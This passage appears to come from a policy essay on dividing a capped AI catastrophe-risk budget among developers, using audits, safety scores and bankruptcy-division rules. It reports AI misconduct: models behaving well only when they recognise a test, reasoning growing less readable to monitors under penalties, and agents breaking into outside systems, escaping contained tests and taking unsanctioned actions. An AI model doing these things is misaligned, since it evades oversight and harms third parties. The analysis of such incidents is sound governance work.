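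Mougan and colleagues also suggest starting with cheap tests, demanding more only when the results are unclear or worrying, and judging the burden relative to the developer's size. Applying the same approach to evidence of benefit would spare a small company the cost of a full economic study before it had customers.

### Gains in North, danger everywhere

Utilitarians can defend the efficiency rule on the grounds that a benefit matters equally whoever receives it, so a regulator that passes up 510 points leaves people worse off than they could have been. Some of those people may be patients who die but would otherwise have lived. If the gains go to the wrong people, governments can redistribute them through taxes and payments.

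It is unclear whether anyone would actually pay. Suppose half the benefit of drug discovery reaches South, but only 5% of the benefit of the other three uses does. The shorter list then gives South about 195 points of benefit for 55 units of risk, while the list with the higher total gives it 85 points for 100 units. South would reasonably reject the list with the higher total because it gives South less than half the benefit and nearly twice the risk.

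Philosophers in the tradition of T. M. Scanlon ask whether a rule could be justified to each person it affects, instead of adding up gains and losses. On one version of this view, everyone exposed to a risk should either expect to gain from it or receive compensation. The payment would have to come in advance, because people who die can't be compensated afterward. If we use the American value of life and assume a catastrophe kills everyone, as in the earlier calculation, the 60 units for autonomous research would require about $6,000 per person each year, or nearly $14 trillion a year for South alone.

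A regulator could reduce the bill by using a lower value of life in poor countries, where people would accept less money for the same risk. But it would then be cheapest to endanger poor people, which is a good reason not to do it. Requiring every individual's consent would let one person block a medicine that millions needed. A workable compromise is to require that each state expect a net gain, then choose the list with the highest total benefit among those that pass. North could make the second list acceptable to South by sharing profits or supplying medicines, provided it made a binding commitment before the risk began.

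Utilitarians need not favour much risk either. If a catastrophe would kill all 4 billion people in the example, one unit of risk equals 40,000 expected deaths a year. Drug discovery, the use with the best ratio, would have to save more than 400,000 lives a year to justify its 10 units by lives saved alone.

### Income, longer lives and future people

The size of the benefit needed to justify a given risk depends heavily on the kind of benefit. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Stanford economist Jones (2025) summarises his earlier model, in which AI raises a society's economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. He was surprised to find that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also makes people live longer.

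A much simpler calculation with values from his 2025 paper shows why. He values the remaining 40 years of a typical American's life at 180 times a year's consumption, or 4.5 times a year's consumption for each year. His formula values a year lived at c times today's consumption at 5.5 − 1/c. Multiplying consumption by ten raises the value of a year only from 4.5 to 5.4, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 5.5. Doubling the number of years doubles their total value. If life is worth V now and AI would add G, the largest acceptable risk is G ÷ (V + G).

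| What AI brings | Largest acceptable risk, present people only | Largest acceptable risk, future people included |
|---|---|---|
| Double consumption | 10% | 3.6% |
| Ten times the consumption | 16.7% | 6.3% |
| Twice as many remaining years | 50% | 25% |

The last column gives future people twice the total weight of present people, as Jones does in a case he calls modest altruism. It also assumes that future people would live equally well if the present generation refused AI, for instance because a safer version came later. If refusing AI now meant losing its benefits forever, future people would gain from it in the same proportion as present people, and the two columns would be equal.

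Over fifty years, the example budget adds up to a total risk of 4.9%. If accepting that risk led to a lasting doubling of consumption, it would be acceptable when only present people count, but too high when future people count as well. Longer lives would justify the risk in either case. These tests favor AI because they assume that the benefits are certain, are shared equally and would not arrive without the risk.

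Jones (2025) instead estimates how much to spend on making AI safer if its development goes ahead. In his baseline, the risk of extinction is 1% over about ten years, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and the best amount to spend is 15.8% of national income every year. That amount falls to 8.3% if a life is valued at $5 million instead of $10 million, and rises to 29.5% with the modest weight on future people. In a third of his simulations the best amount is zero, because the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it. A regulator that used this kind of model to rank AI projects would have to choose those values first, and the choice could easily affect the ranking more than any difference between the projects.

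### Proven benefits against forecasts

Incumbents start with an advantage because they have sales records, customers and studies of their products, while a latecomer has only a forecast. If D proposed the drug discovery project and a cautious regulator halved the claimed benefit, the ratio would drop from 30 points per unit to 15, and the project would fall from first place to joint last. The chlorpyrifos list shows a similar bias, since the stakeholders who spoke up were defending existing uses.

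But the incumbents' records and user numbers describe their existing products, not a more dangerous successor. A's 900 points for autonomous research are also a forecast, so the regulator should discount them as heavily as D's 300. If the regulator compared each product with the next best alternative, D would gain further by serving people in South who have no good substitute, but not by copying A's chat service.

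D still needs a way to back its forecast with results. The regulator could lend it a few units from the reserve for a two-year trial and measure the results as it does for A. If the project did well, D could use that evidence to compete for a larger allowance. But if frontier research brings increasing returns, a small trial will understate what D could do with a larger allowance. The regulator would then have to bet on D before it had the evidence, as investors once did with A.

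## Should developers earn larger allowances by demonstrating safety?

A regulator could ask every developer to demonstrate that its work is safe, and give larger allowances to those that succeed. But an allowance is permission to create risk, so this rule would reward safe developers by letting them create more risk.

We can mostly resolve the puzzle by separating a developer's total risk from the risk of each thing it does. Suppose developers A and B share a risk budget of 50 units. A completes 10 tasks for each unit of risk, and B completes 40. To avoid having to rank benefits, we assume all tasks are equally valuable.

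| Allowances | A | B | Tasks completed | Risk from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25 units | 25 units | 250 + 1,000 = 1,250 | 50 units |
| 15 units move from A to B | 10 units | 40 units | 100 + 1,600 = 1,700 | 50 units |
| B gets 15 new units | 25 units | 40 units | 250 + 1,600 = 1,850 | 65 units |
| A loses 15 units, B gets 5 | 10 units | 30 units | 100 + 1,200 = 1,300 | 40 units |

Moving 15 units from A to B raises output by 36% without changing the total risk, because A's risk falls by as much as B's rises. Giving B 15 new units would instead raise the total risk, and everyone else would bear the increase. The public can also share in the gain from a transfer, as the last row shows. If the regulator cancels 10 of the 15 units it takes from A, the two developers complete slightly more tasks than under equal allowances, with a fifth less risk.

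Even a fixed allowance rewards safety. If developer A improved its safeguards enough to complete 20 tasks per unit of risk instead of 10, its 25 units would cover 500 tasks instead of 250. An earned allowance therefore has to add enough safety or output beyond this to justify the effort of measuring who deserves it.

### Gates, sliding shares and penalties

The simplest design gives each developer a fixed allowance that it cannot use until it proves that its risk will stay within that amount. The total stays capped because this proof only unlocks allowances already counted in the budget. It is hard to decide how much proof to require. If Westover is right that nobody yet knows how to argue compellingly that a dangerous model is safe, a strict standard would prevent every developer from using its allowance. That might be the right policy, but it would amount to a ban on frontier AI, and governments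 should decide on a ban openly.

A sliding share gives more units to developers with better safety results. If the regulator divides the 50 units in proportion to tasks per unit of risk, A gets 10 and B gets 40. If A then improves to 20 tasks per unit, its allowance rises to 16.7 units and its output rises from 100 tasks to 333. Under a fixed allowance, its output would only double, so the sliding share gives A a stronger reason to improve.

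But A's improvement would also cut B's allowance from 40 units to 33.3, though B had done nothing wrong. B would then have a reason to keep its safety methods secret, which is a serious defect because a good safeguard does the most good when every developer uses it. Developers could also gain by exaggerating. If A falsely claimed 20 tasks per unit, its recorded risk would be 16.7 units while its actual risk was 33.3. And if output per unit is all that matters, the regulator should give B all 50 units, which would produce 2,000 tasks and close A.

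Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled a related choice, whether a government should make computing power cheaper for one of several companies racing to build AI. Each company divides the computing power it buys between safety and performance. In the model, subsidising a company that was much more cautious than its rivals usually made a disaster less likely, but subsidising one that was only somewhat more cautious often made a disaster more likely. A very large subsidy to one company could reduce the risk of disaster to any level the government chose, because the others could no longer compete and the favoured company could afford to concentrate on safety.

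This supports a sliding share less strongly than it first seems to. The result in favour of the much more cautious company assumes that only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. It doesn't hold in general when each company carries its own risk, as a risk budget assumes. The model also has no cap on total risk. Under a measurable cap, favouring B could not raise the total, but if the regulator allocated compute as a proxy for risk, a modest bonus for a slightly safer developer might increase total risk.

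Under the third design, the regulator takes units away after an incident. The regulator doesn't have to forecast how a model will behave, but it can act only after something has gone wrong, and only if it finds out.

### Should the safest developers get less?

One principle in climate policy supports the opposite approach, giving smaller allowances to the countries most able to cut their emissions, because they can afford clean technology and poorer countries need room to grow. *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation* applies this principle to AI. Developers with advanced safety teams would get smaller risk budgets because they can afford verification, and early-stage projects would get larger ones.

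If the regulator reversed the sliding share, A would have 40 units and B 10. Each would complete 400 tasks, and the total of 800 would be less than half the total under the sliding share. A developer that built a good safety team would also lose part of its allowance.

The climate principle is more sensible than this version of it, because being able to make cuts is different from having already made them. A rich country that still burns coal could cut its emissions a great deal but has done little so far. The AI equivalent is a wealthy developer with weak safeguards, and it is reasonable to demand the largest cuts from that developer. B's 40 tasks per unit are a record of cuts it has already made. The case for leniency towards beginners is also weaker than in climate policy, because an inexperienced developer's experiments expose other people to its mistakes.

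Ability to pay is a better guide to who should pay. If A and B, the richer developers, financed D's first safety tests, they would carry more of the cost of reducing risk, and D would still have to show that its systems were safe before using its units.

### What a clean record shows

B has never caused a catastrophe, but neither has any other developer. By the earlier calculation, n clean years put the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate at about 3/n, so B would need about 12,000 clean years to confirm a risk of 25 units from its record alone. Ten clean years show only that the yearly risk is below about 26%. They also barely help identify the safer developer, because a developer at 25 units has a 99.75% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, and one at 100 units has a 99% chance.

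Near misses happen more often than catastrophes, so they could provide evidence sooner. Suppose one in 1,000 serious control failures leads to catastrophe. A developer with a risk of 25 units would then have a serious control failure about once every four years, and 12 years without one would be enough to confirm that its risk is no higher than 25 units. But the ratio is a guess. If one in 100 failures led to catastrophe, the same 12 years would only support a claim that the risk is no higher than 250 units.

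Comparing developers' incident counts also requires a common definition of an incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that US agencies published one in October 2026. In a control incident, an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside is harmed. A near miss creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident without becoming one. The guidance is voluntary, so it doesn't yet produce comparable records.

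### Safety cases and levels of assurance

Experience is too slow a test of safety, so most of the proof has to come from argument and inspection. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) emphasise in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that a safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show otherwise. In nuclear power and some other industries, a regulator must approve the safety case before granting a licence.

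Their sketch for a frontier model sets the limit at a hundredth of a unit, a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument is that the model couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. Experts specify which capabilities would be dangerous, tests show that the model lacks them, and the developer adds a margin for a year of improvements in how people use the model. If the improvements exceed that margin, the developer must write a new safety case.

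This argument no longer holds once a model has the dangerous capabilities. The developer then has to show that its safeguards are effective or that the model won't use those capabilities, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that reliable methods for this don't exist yet. They also report that practitioners in other industries mostly consider safety cases effective, though there is little empirical evidence for this. Critics, they note, think safety cases can create false confidence.

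A safety case is better suited to a pass/fail test than to adjusting a developer's share of the risk budget according to how safe it is. A safety case is an argument that risk is below some level, such as 25 units. Showing that one developer is four times as safe as another would require precise estimates for both, made by the same method.

Someone independent also has to check the argument. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support. The readiness column gives the paper's forecasts at the time, and the last two dates assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

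| Level | What auditors do | What they could still miss | Rough cost | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Test one system for weeks, relying heavily on what the company tells them | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Spend months on several systems, internal records and staff interviews | Hidden training runs, problems outside their samples | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
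| AAL-3 | Monitor the company for years with full access to its models | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampered monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Verify continuously, inspect hardware and arrive unannounced | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

AAL-1 is the recommended minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 is the recommended near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Only the top two levels are meant to catch a company determined to deceive its auditors, and a company with billions of dollars' worth of units at stake would have a strong motive to deceive them.

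A higher assurance level shouldn't earn a larger allowance by itself, because a thorough audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. The level could instead determine how large a safety margin the developer must leave. Suppose, for illustration, that the regulator multiplies a developer's estimated risk by 4 after an AAL-1 audit, by 2 after AAL-2 and by 1.2 after AAL-3. With a fixed allowance of 25 units, B could do work with an estimated risk of 6.25, 12.5 or 20.8 units, which means 250, 500 or about 830 tasks. Better proof would let B do more work without taking anything from A, and B would have no reason to hide its safety methods from A.

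Brundage and colleagues would audit the whole company, because a company might show auditors a well-behaved product while running a riskier model internally. The concern is realistic, since the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 came from an internal research model at OpenAI (Lemieux and Abouzeid, *Deviant Machines*, 2026). An allowance based only on released products would not have accounted for them.

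Auditors must also be free to deliver bad news. Anthropic has chosen the consulting firm Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator", with access similar to an employee's. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. This independence would matter even more if an auditor's findings determined a developer's allowance. Under the AAL proposal, someone other than the audited company must pay an AAL-3 auditor.

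### Could a published safety score decide the shares?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, already scores AI companies on safety. The summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) assessed nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven experts reviewed the evidence and graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The last column below shows the result if a regulator divided the example budget in proportion to the overall scores, which the institute did not propose.

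| Company | Overall grade (score) | Existential safety | Allowance by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | D+ | 23.2 units |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | D+ | 19.9 units |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | D | 17.5 units |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | F | 11.5 units |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | 7.7 units |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | 7.6 units |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | 5.7 units |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | 4.1 units |
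| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | 2.9 units |

The formula distributes all 100 units even though no company scored above a C+ and six of the nine failed on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling very advanced systems. Any sliding share that rewards developers only for outperforming one another has this weakness. A gate requiring at least a B would have admitted none of the nine companies.

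The index also measures practices rather than the probability of catastrophe. Its indicators include watermarking, user privacy and whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. A company with few safety policies and weak models may be less dangerous than one with good policies and the most capable models in the world. The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places. Answering was one of the indicators, though they may well be the safest five. If units depended on the score, every company would fill in the survey and copy the policies that earned marks, and the score would be a worse measure of how they behave.

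### Models that recognise a test

Tests of the models themselves look more objective than grades for company policy, but they are useful only if a model behaves during the test as it would elsewhere. Lemieux and Abouzeid use the term evaluation awareness for behaviour that changes when a model infers that someone is testing it.

Suppose two models each break their operators' rules in 4% of ordinary tasks but behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test. If the first recognises half of its tests and the second recognises nine in ten, auditors will measure failure rates of 2% and 0.4%. The second model would look five times as safe, so a sliding share based on these tests would give its developer five times as many units, although the two models are equally dangerous in use. More capable models are probably better at spotting tests, so the error would tend to favour the developers whose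 models need the most caution.

Penalties can destroy evidence too. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite experiments in which penalising a model for the content of its visible reasoning made that reasoning less useful for monitoring. If a developer lost units whenever auditors found a suspicious plan in a model's reasoning, its easiest response would be to train the model not to write such plans down.

Auditors can reduce the problem by examining a model's internal workings for signs that it is deliberately underperforming, as in the AAL-2 proposal, and by sampling its behavior in real use. Neither method is precise enough to justify treating a measured rate of 0.4% as five times better than 2%. Basing allowances on a few broad bands or a single pass mark would be easier to defend.

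### What would the rule have done in 2026?

The incidents of 2026 allow a rough check on the design that removes units after something goes wrong. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into outside systems during tests or training that year. Suppose the regulator had started from the shares in the index table, halved those of the three companies, and divided the forfeited units among the other six. The three companies, which are the safest by the institute's measure, would have fallen from a combined 60.6 units to 30.3, and the other six would have risen from 39.4 to 69.7. The companies with failing grades would have gained 77% each if they had disclosed no incidents of their own.

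Giving a developer a larger allowance for a clean record is hard to defend, since a company may have no incidents on record because it didn't look for any or didn't report them. Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that the public record can't be used to estimate how often incidents occur, because it includes only the cases that were disclosed. Careful testing also produces incidents, so a developer that refuses it can end up with a cleaner record. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents built on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model access to the internet, and 10 of 122 runs included unsanctioned actions.

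The penalty would also have fallen unevenly between countries. Homeland Security News Wire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* points out that Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not necessarily to the public. Papers that Chinese labs published in 2026 describe agents that cheated and tried to break out of contained tests, so the lack of publicly reported incidents is weak evidence that their models are safer.

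Companies were slow to disclose incidents even when they had no risk allowance to lose. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports on 59 public incidents that a security firm had collected by the end of October. The median delay between an agent's first harmful action and disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% identified the exact model and version.

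The law gave companies little reason to be quicker. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that California's reporting duty covers a narrow class of critical incidents and that no escape so far has clearly qualified. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. The Office may have been right, but other companies will have noticed that the report led to an investigation. Hoefer adds that a candid report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what the company knew and when.

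An allowance would greatly raise the stakes of reporting an incident. At the earlier price of $100 million a unit, a penalty of 10 units would cost $1 billion a year. Suppose B holds 25 units and loses 10 if it reports an incident, or all 25 if someone discovers that it hid one. If B cares only about keeping units, it does better by staying silent whenever the chance of discovery is below 40%. If it lost only 2 units for reporting, it would do better by staying silent only when that chance was below 8%.

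So the rule probably would have discouraged some, but not all, disclosures in 2026. The Gemini break-ins became public when *The Wall Street Journal* asked Google for comment, and a victim or an outside tester will often notice an attack. Incidents that only the developer sees are the most likely to go unreported. Anthropic, for example, told the US government that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real government website. Nobody was hurt, but a regulator would want to know about it.

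*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites EU aviation rules that combine compulsory and voluntary reports, remove identifying details and avoid punishing people for honest mistakes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that reporting systems may work better with safe harbours, which protect those who report. But with only a handful of frontier developers, removing names would hide little, so the protection would have to come from limiting penalties. A regulator could impose no lasting loss for incidents reported promptly, suspend the activity that caused the incident until the developer had fixed the problem, and keep heavy penalties for concealment and repeated carelessness. Any forfeited units should lapse, so that rivals don't profit and total risk falls.

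### Who can afford the proof?

An earned allowance could favour incumbents even if everyone measured safety perfectly. A larger allowance lets a developer earn more revenue, hire more safety staff and produce better evidence for its next review. The public benefits if this actually improves safety, but newcomers find it harder to compete.

The auditor's fee is the smallest part of the problem. At $100 million a unit, even a $5 million audit costs a twentieth of one unit. That would burden a small company with no revenue, but hardly one that could afford to train a frontier model. The internal work is more expensive, because the developer needs people who can run the tests, secure the models and keep records that an auditor can follow. A and B already have those people and years of logs, whereas D's first safety case would have to rely on tests and on plans for systems it hadn't yet built.

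If a sliding share counted years of good behaviour, D could only wait for its share to grow. A gate would be better for D, which could pass on its first day with a good safety case. D could begin with a few units from the reserve and the larger safety margin suggested earlier for newcomers, but A should face the same margin for any new model that its old records don't cover. Buhl and colleagues suggest shared templates and guidance to reduce the burden of documentation, which would help D more than A.

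Incumbents may also write the standard. They understand the technology best, so a regulator will ask them what good practice looks like, and they are likely to describe their own. If the standard required a particular monitoring system that A had patented, D might fail with a cheaper one that worked just as well. A safety case lowers this barrier because the developer has to demonstrate a result but can choose the method. But a reviewer must judge each case individually, which makes favouritism easier. Buhl and colleagues also think regulators may rely more on industry for information if they never have to specify good practice themselves.

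Brundage and colleagues propose an independent body to set standards for auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. They want many of its board members to come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and they want several governments to be able to appoint and remove members. For a worldwide budget, some of those governments should come from states without a frontier developer, like South. These governments would have good reason to keep the standard strict, because their people bear the risk, and to keep it open to newcomers like D.

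## Can the mathematics of competing claims pick a fair division?

The rules discussed so far divide the budget by some fact about the developers, such as their past risk or their safety record. Economists who study claims problems start instead from what each party asks for. In a claims problem, a fixed amount must be divided among parties whose claims add up to more than that amount, as when a bankrupt company owes more than it has. The economists look for methods of division with properties that all the parties could accept.

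O'Neill (1980), in *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud*, gave the subject its mathematical form in a paper that a journal published in 1982. Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, surveys the work that followed. In the standard model, n claimants have claims c₁ to cₙ on an endowment E, and the claims add up to at least E. A rule gives every such problem exactly one list of awards, x₁ to xₙ, that meets two conditions:

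0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ cᵢ for every claimant i, and x₁ + … + xₙ = E.

Nobody has to pay in, nobody gets more than they claimed, and the rule gives out the whole endowment.

### Four rules for the same claims

In the running example, E is 100 units. Suppose A, B and C claim their present risk and D claims the 40 units it plans. The claims add up to 240, so any rule leaves 140 units of claims unmet. The table shows four well-known rules. In each formula, c is a developer's claim and λ is whatever number makes the awards add up to 100.

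| Rule | Award | A (claims 120) | B (claims 60) | C (claims 20) | D (claims 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | λc | 50 units | 25 units | 8.3 units | 16.7 units |
| Constrained equal awards | the smaller of c and λ | 26.7 units | 26.7 units | 20 units | 26.7 units |
| Constrained equal losses | c − λ, or 0 if that is negative | 80 units | 20 units | 0 units | 0 units |
| Talmud | the smaller of c/2 and λ | 40 units | 30 units | 10 units | 20 units |

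The proportional rule gives every developer the same percentage of its claim, here 41.7%. Each claimed unit counts equally, whoever claims it. Grandfathering applies this rule with recorded activity as the claim. D gets its 16.7 units here only because its plans count as a claim.

Constrained equal awards gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claimed. C takes its 20 units and the others share the remaining 80. The medieval scholar Maimonides adopted this rule for insolvent estates. It is most appealing when there is very little to divide. Aumann and Maschler (1985), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, point out that when an estate is no bigger than the smallest debt, the part of any debt that exceeds the whole estate might well be irrelevant, since no creditor can get more than there is.

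The constrained equal losses rule instead divides the shortfall equally, except that no developer can lose more than it claimed. An equal split of the missing 140 units would take 35 from each developer, but C claimed only 20. C therefore loses 20 and the other three lose 40 each, which leaves D with nothing and A with two-thirds of its claim.

The Talmud rule comes from a puzzle in the Babylonian Talmud, a compendium of Jewish law, about three creditors owed 100, 200 and 300. From an estate of 100, each gets a third. From an estate of 300, they get 50, 100 and 150, in proportion to the debts. But from an estate of 200, they get 50, 75 and 75, which is neither equal nor proportional. Aumann and Maschler found one rule that produces all three divisions.

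Aumann and Maschler based the Talmud rule on another Talmudic case, in which one person claims a whole garment and another claims half of it. The second person concedes half the garment to the first, and they split the disputed half equally, so the first gets three-quarters and the second a quarter. With more than two creditors, the rule requires every pair to divide their combined award this way. Aumann and Maschler proved that every problem has exactly one division that meets this requirement. In the example, A and B together get 70 units. B claims only 60, so it concedes 10 to A, and they split the other 60. That gives A 40 units and B 30, as in the table.

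The formula in the table applies when the budget is no more than half the total claims, which here is 120 units. In that case, no developer gets more than half its claim. With a larger budget, the rule equalises losses instead, but no developer loses more than half its claim. Aumann and Maschler think creditors who recover less than half a debt are happy with whatever they get, while those who recover more than half mind the loss. They think it unjust for one creditor to recover most of a debt while another loses most of theirs.

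O'Neill also proposed a rule in which the developers arrive in random order and each takes everything it claims until the budget runs out. Each developer's share is its average over all possible orders, so none gains an advantage from actually having come first. This gives A 45 units, B 28.3, C 8.3 and D 18.3.

### What should a rule guarantee?

A's allowance ranges from 26.7 to 80 units, depending on the rule. Economists compare rules using axioms, which are properties that a good rule should have.

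Some axioms exclude very little. All four rules satisfy equal treatment of equals, which requires that developers with the same claim get the same allowance. They also satisfy both versions of monotonicity: a larger budget must not reduce anyone's allowance, and a larger claim must not reduce the claimant's own allowance.

A rule is consistent if, when some claimants take their awards and leave, the regulator can apply it again to what remains and the other claimants get the same awards as before. Aumann and Maschler describe how Alexander Hamilton's method for dividing seats in the US House of Representatives fails a similar test. When Oklahoma became a state in 1907, the House grew by the five seats that Oklahoma was due, yet under Hamilton's method New York would still have lost a seat to Maine.

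All four rules are consistent, but averaging the proportional and equal-awards divisions is not. The average gives A 38.3 units, B 25.8, C 14.2 and D 21.7. If A leaves with its units and the regulator divides the rest the same way, C's award rises to 15.1 and D's falls to 20.7. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (2026) proposes a family of compromises between these two rules that avoids this problem.

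Small claimants may want a guaranteed minimum. One version guarantees each of n claimants at least 1/n of its claim, or 1/n of the endowment if its claim exceeds the endowment. In the example, the minimum is 25 units for A, 15 for B, 5 for C and 10 for D. Constrained equal losses gives C and D less than their minimums. The proportional rule meets every minimum in the example, but it would not if A claimed 1,200 units, because D would then get only about 3.

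A stronger protection requires the regulator to grant a claim in full if the budget could cover every claim once all larger ones were cut to that size. C's claim of 20 qualifies because four claims of 20 add up to only 80. Of the four rules, only constrained equal awards gives C all 20 units.

A regulator might also have to cut the budget later, say from 100 units to 80. It could then apply the rule either to the original claims or to the developers' current allowances. Three of the rules give the same result either way. Under the Talmud rule, starting from the original claims gives A 25 units, B 25, C 10 and D 20, while starting from the current allowances gives A 35, B 25, C 5 and D 15. A would therefore argue for using the current allowances, and C and D for using the original claims.

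| Property | Proportional | Equal awards | Equal losses | Talmud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment, consistency and monotonicity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guaranteed minimum for small claims | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Same result from claims or allowances after a cut | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nobody gains by merging | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the budget is at most half the claims |
| Nobody gains by splitting | Yes | No | Yes | Only if the budget is at least half the claims |

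### Splitting, merging and exaggerating

Under constrained equal awards, A can gain by splitting into two firms that each claim 60 units. Each of the five claimants then gets 20 units, so A's owners hold 40 instead of 26.7. If A split into 12 firms that each claimed 10 units, its owners would hold 80.

Constrained equal losses rewards merging. If B and D claim separately, B gets 20 units and D gets none. If they merge and claim 100 units together, they get 40, and A's allowance falls from 80 to 60. Under the Talmud rule, either splitting or merging can be rewarded, depending on the size of the budget. With 100 units, splitting A in two raises its owners' total from 40 to 46.7. With 150 units, B and D would raise their total from 50 to 60 by merging.

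de Frutos (1999), in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem*, calls a rule non-manipulable if no group of claimants can ever gain by merging their claims into one, and no claimant can ever gain by dividing its claim among several. This must hold for every finite set of claimants, every list of claims and every endowment the claims can exhaust. The theorem then reads: "There is exactly one non manipulable bankruptcy rule: the proportional rule."

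The example shows how the proof works. All four claims are multiples of 20, so A could split into six claimants with claims of 20, B into three and D into two, while C stays whole. If splitting never changes a developer's total, the original division must match the division among these 12 equal claimants. De Frutos shows that a non-manipulable rule must treat equals equally, so each of the 12 gets 8.3 units. A therefore gets 50 units, B gets 25, C gets 8.3 and D gets 16.7, which are the proportional awards. For claims that can't be split into equal parts this way, the proof uses fractions that approximate them as closely as needed from above and below. Calleja and Llerena Garrés (2022) found that when claims are positive rational numbers, it is enough to rule out gains from merging and splitting by identical claimants.

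The theorem is a good reason to prefer the proportional rule where companies can easily reorganise. But it assumes that the total claimed stays the same, and under the proportional rule developers can gain by exaggerating their claims. If A doubles its claim to 240 units, its allowance rises from 50 to 66.7. D would also get 66.7 units if it claimed 400 and the other claims stayed as they are now. To raise its baseline, a developer at least has to expand its activity, but it may be able to inflate a claim based on plans without spending anything.

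Exaggeration benefits a claimant even more under constrained equal losses, where A could take the whole budget by claiming 160 units. Under equal awards or the Talmud rule, A gains nothing by claiming more than 120 units. Smaller claimants might still gain by exaggerating, since under equal awards C could raise its award from 20 units to 25 by claiming 25 or more.

The regulator could cap each claim at the whole budget. Under the proportional rule, A's claim would then count as 100 units and D would get 18.2 units for its claim of 40. But D could still raise its claim to 100 and get 35.7. The standard model takes claims as given, so it doesn't account for this strategy. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) extends the model to include litigation costs and claimants who choose what to report. An AI regulator could similarly discourage large claims by requiring evidence for each unit.

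### Dividing the carbon budget

The closest application so far is to climate policy. *The global carbon budget* (Giménez-Gómez, Teixidó-Figueras and Vilella, 2016) treated the carbon dioxide that the world could emit between 2000 and 2050 as a bankrupt's estate. It took each region's claim from the most carbon-intensive scenario of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, assuming that countries would ask for as much as they could. The claims totalled 2,736 billion tonnes. The paper then divided among the regions a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes, which carried an estimated 25% chance of more than 2°C of warming.

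| Region | Claim | Proportional | Equal awards | Equal losses | Talmud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries in economic transition | 300 | 110 | 250 | 0 | 150 |
| Africa and Latin America | 619 | 226 | 250 | 140 | 283 |
| OECD members in 1990 | 768 | 281 | 250 | 290 | 283 |
| Asia | 1,049 | 383 | 250 | 570 | 283 |

The equal awards rule gives Asia, which has more than half the world's people, the same amount as the countries in transition, because it treats each region as one claimant regardless of population.

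Giménez-Gómez and his co-authors recommend the Talmud rule because it is the only one of the four that satisfies all seven principles on their list. One of these is self-duality, which requires the same result whether negotiators divide the permitted emissions or the cuts. This would be useful in talks where some countries think in terms of rights and others in terms of sacrifices. The proportional rule also satisfies self-duality but fails two of the other principles.

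A different list of properties would lead to a different rule. If the list included resistance to both merging and splitting, de Frutos's theorem would leave only the proportional rule. Giménez-Gómez and colleagues appear to have overlooked this. They write that consistency makes a rule immune to partitions and mergers, and that if the OECD region split in two, the other regions would keep their original shares. But under their recommended rule and the 1,000 billion tonne budget, two equal halves of the OECD region would get a combined 384 billion tonnes instead of 283. The shares of Asia and of the Africa and Latin America region would each fall to 233.

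The Talmud rule is also very sensitive to the size of the budget. In another test, with a budget of 1,440 billion tonnes, slightly more than half the total claims, Asia's share rises from 283 to 596 billion tonnes, while the countries in transition get nothing extra. Asia gets 71% of the increase. An AI regulator unsure whether to set the budget at 100 units or 150 would face the same problem, because A would get all 50 additional units.

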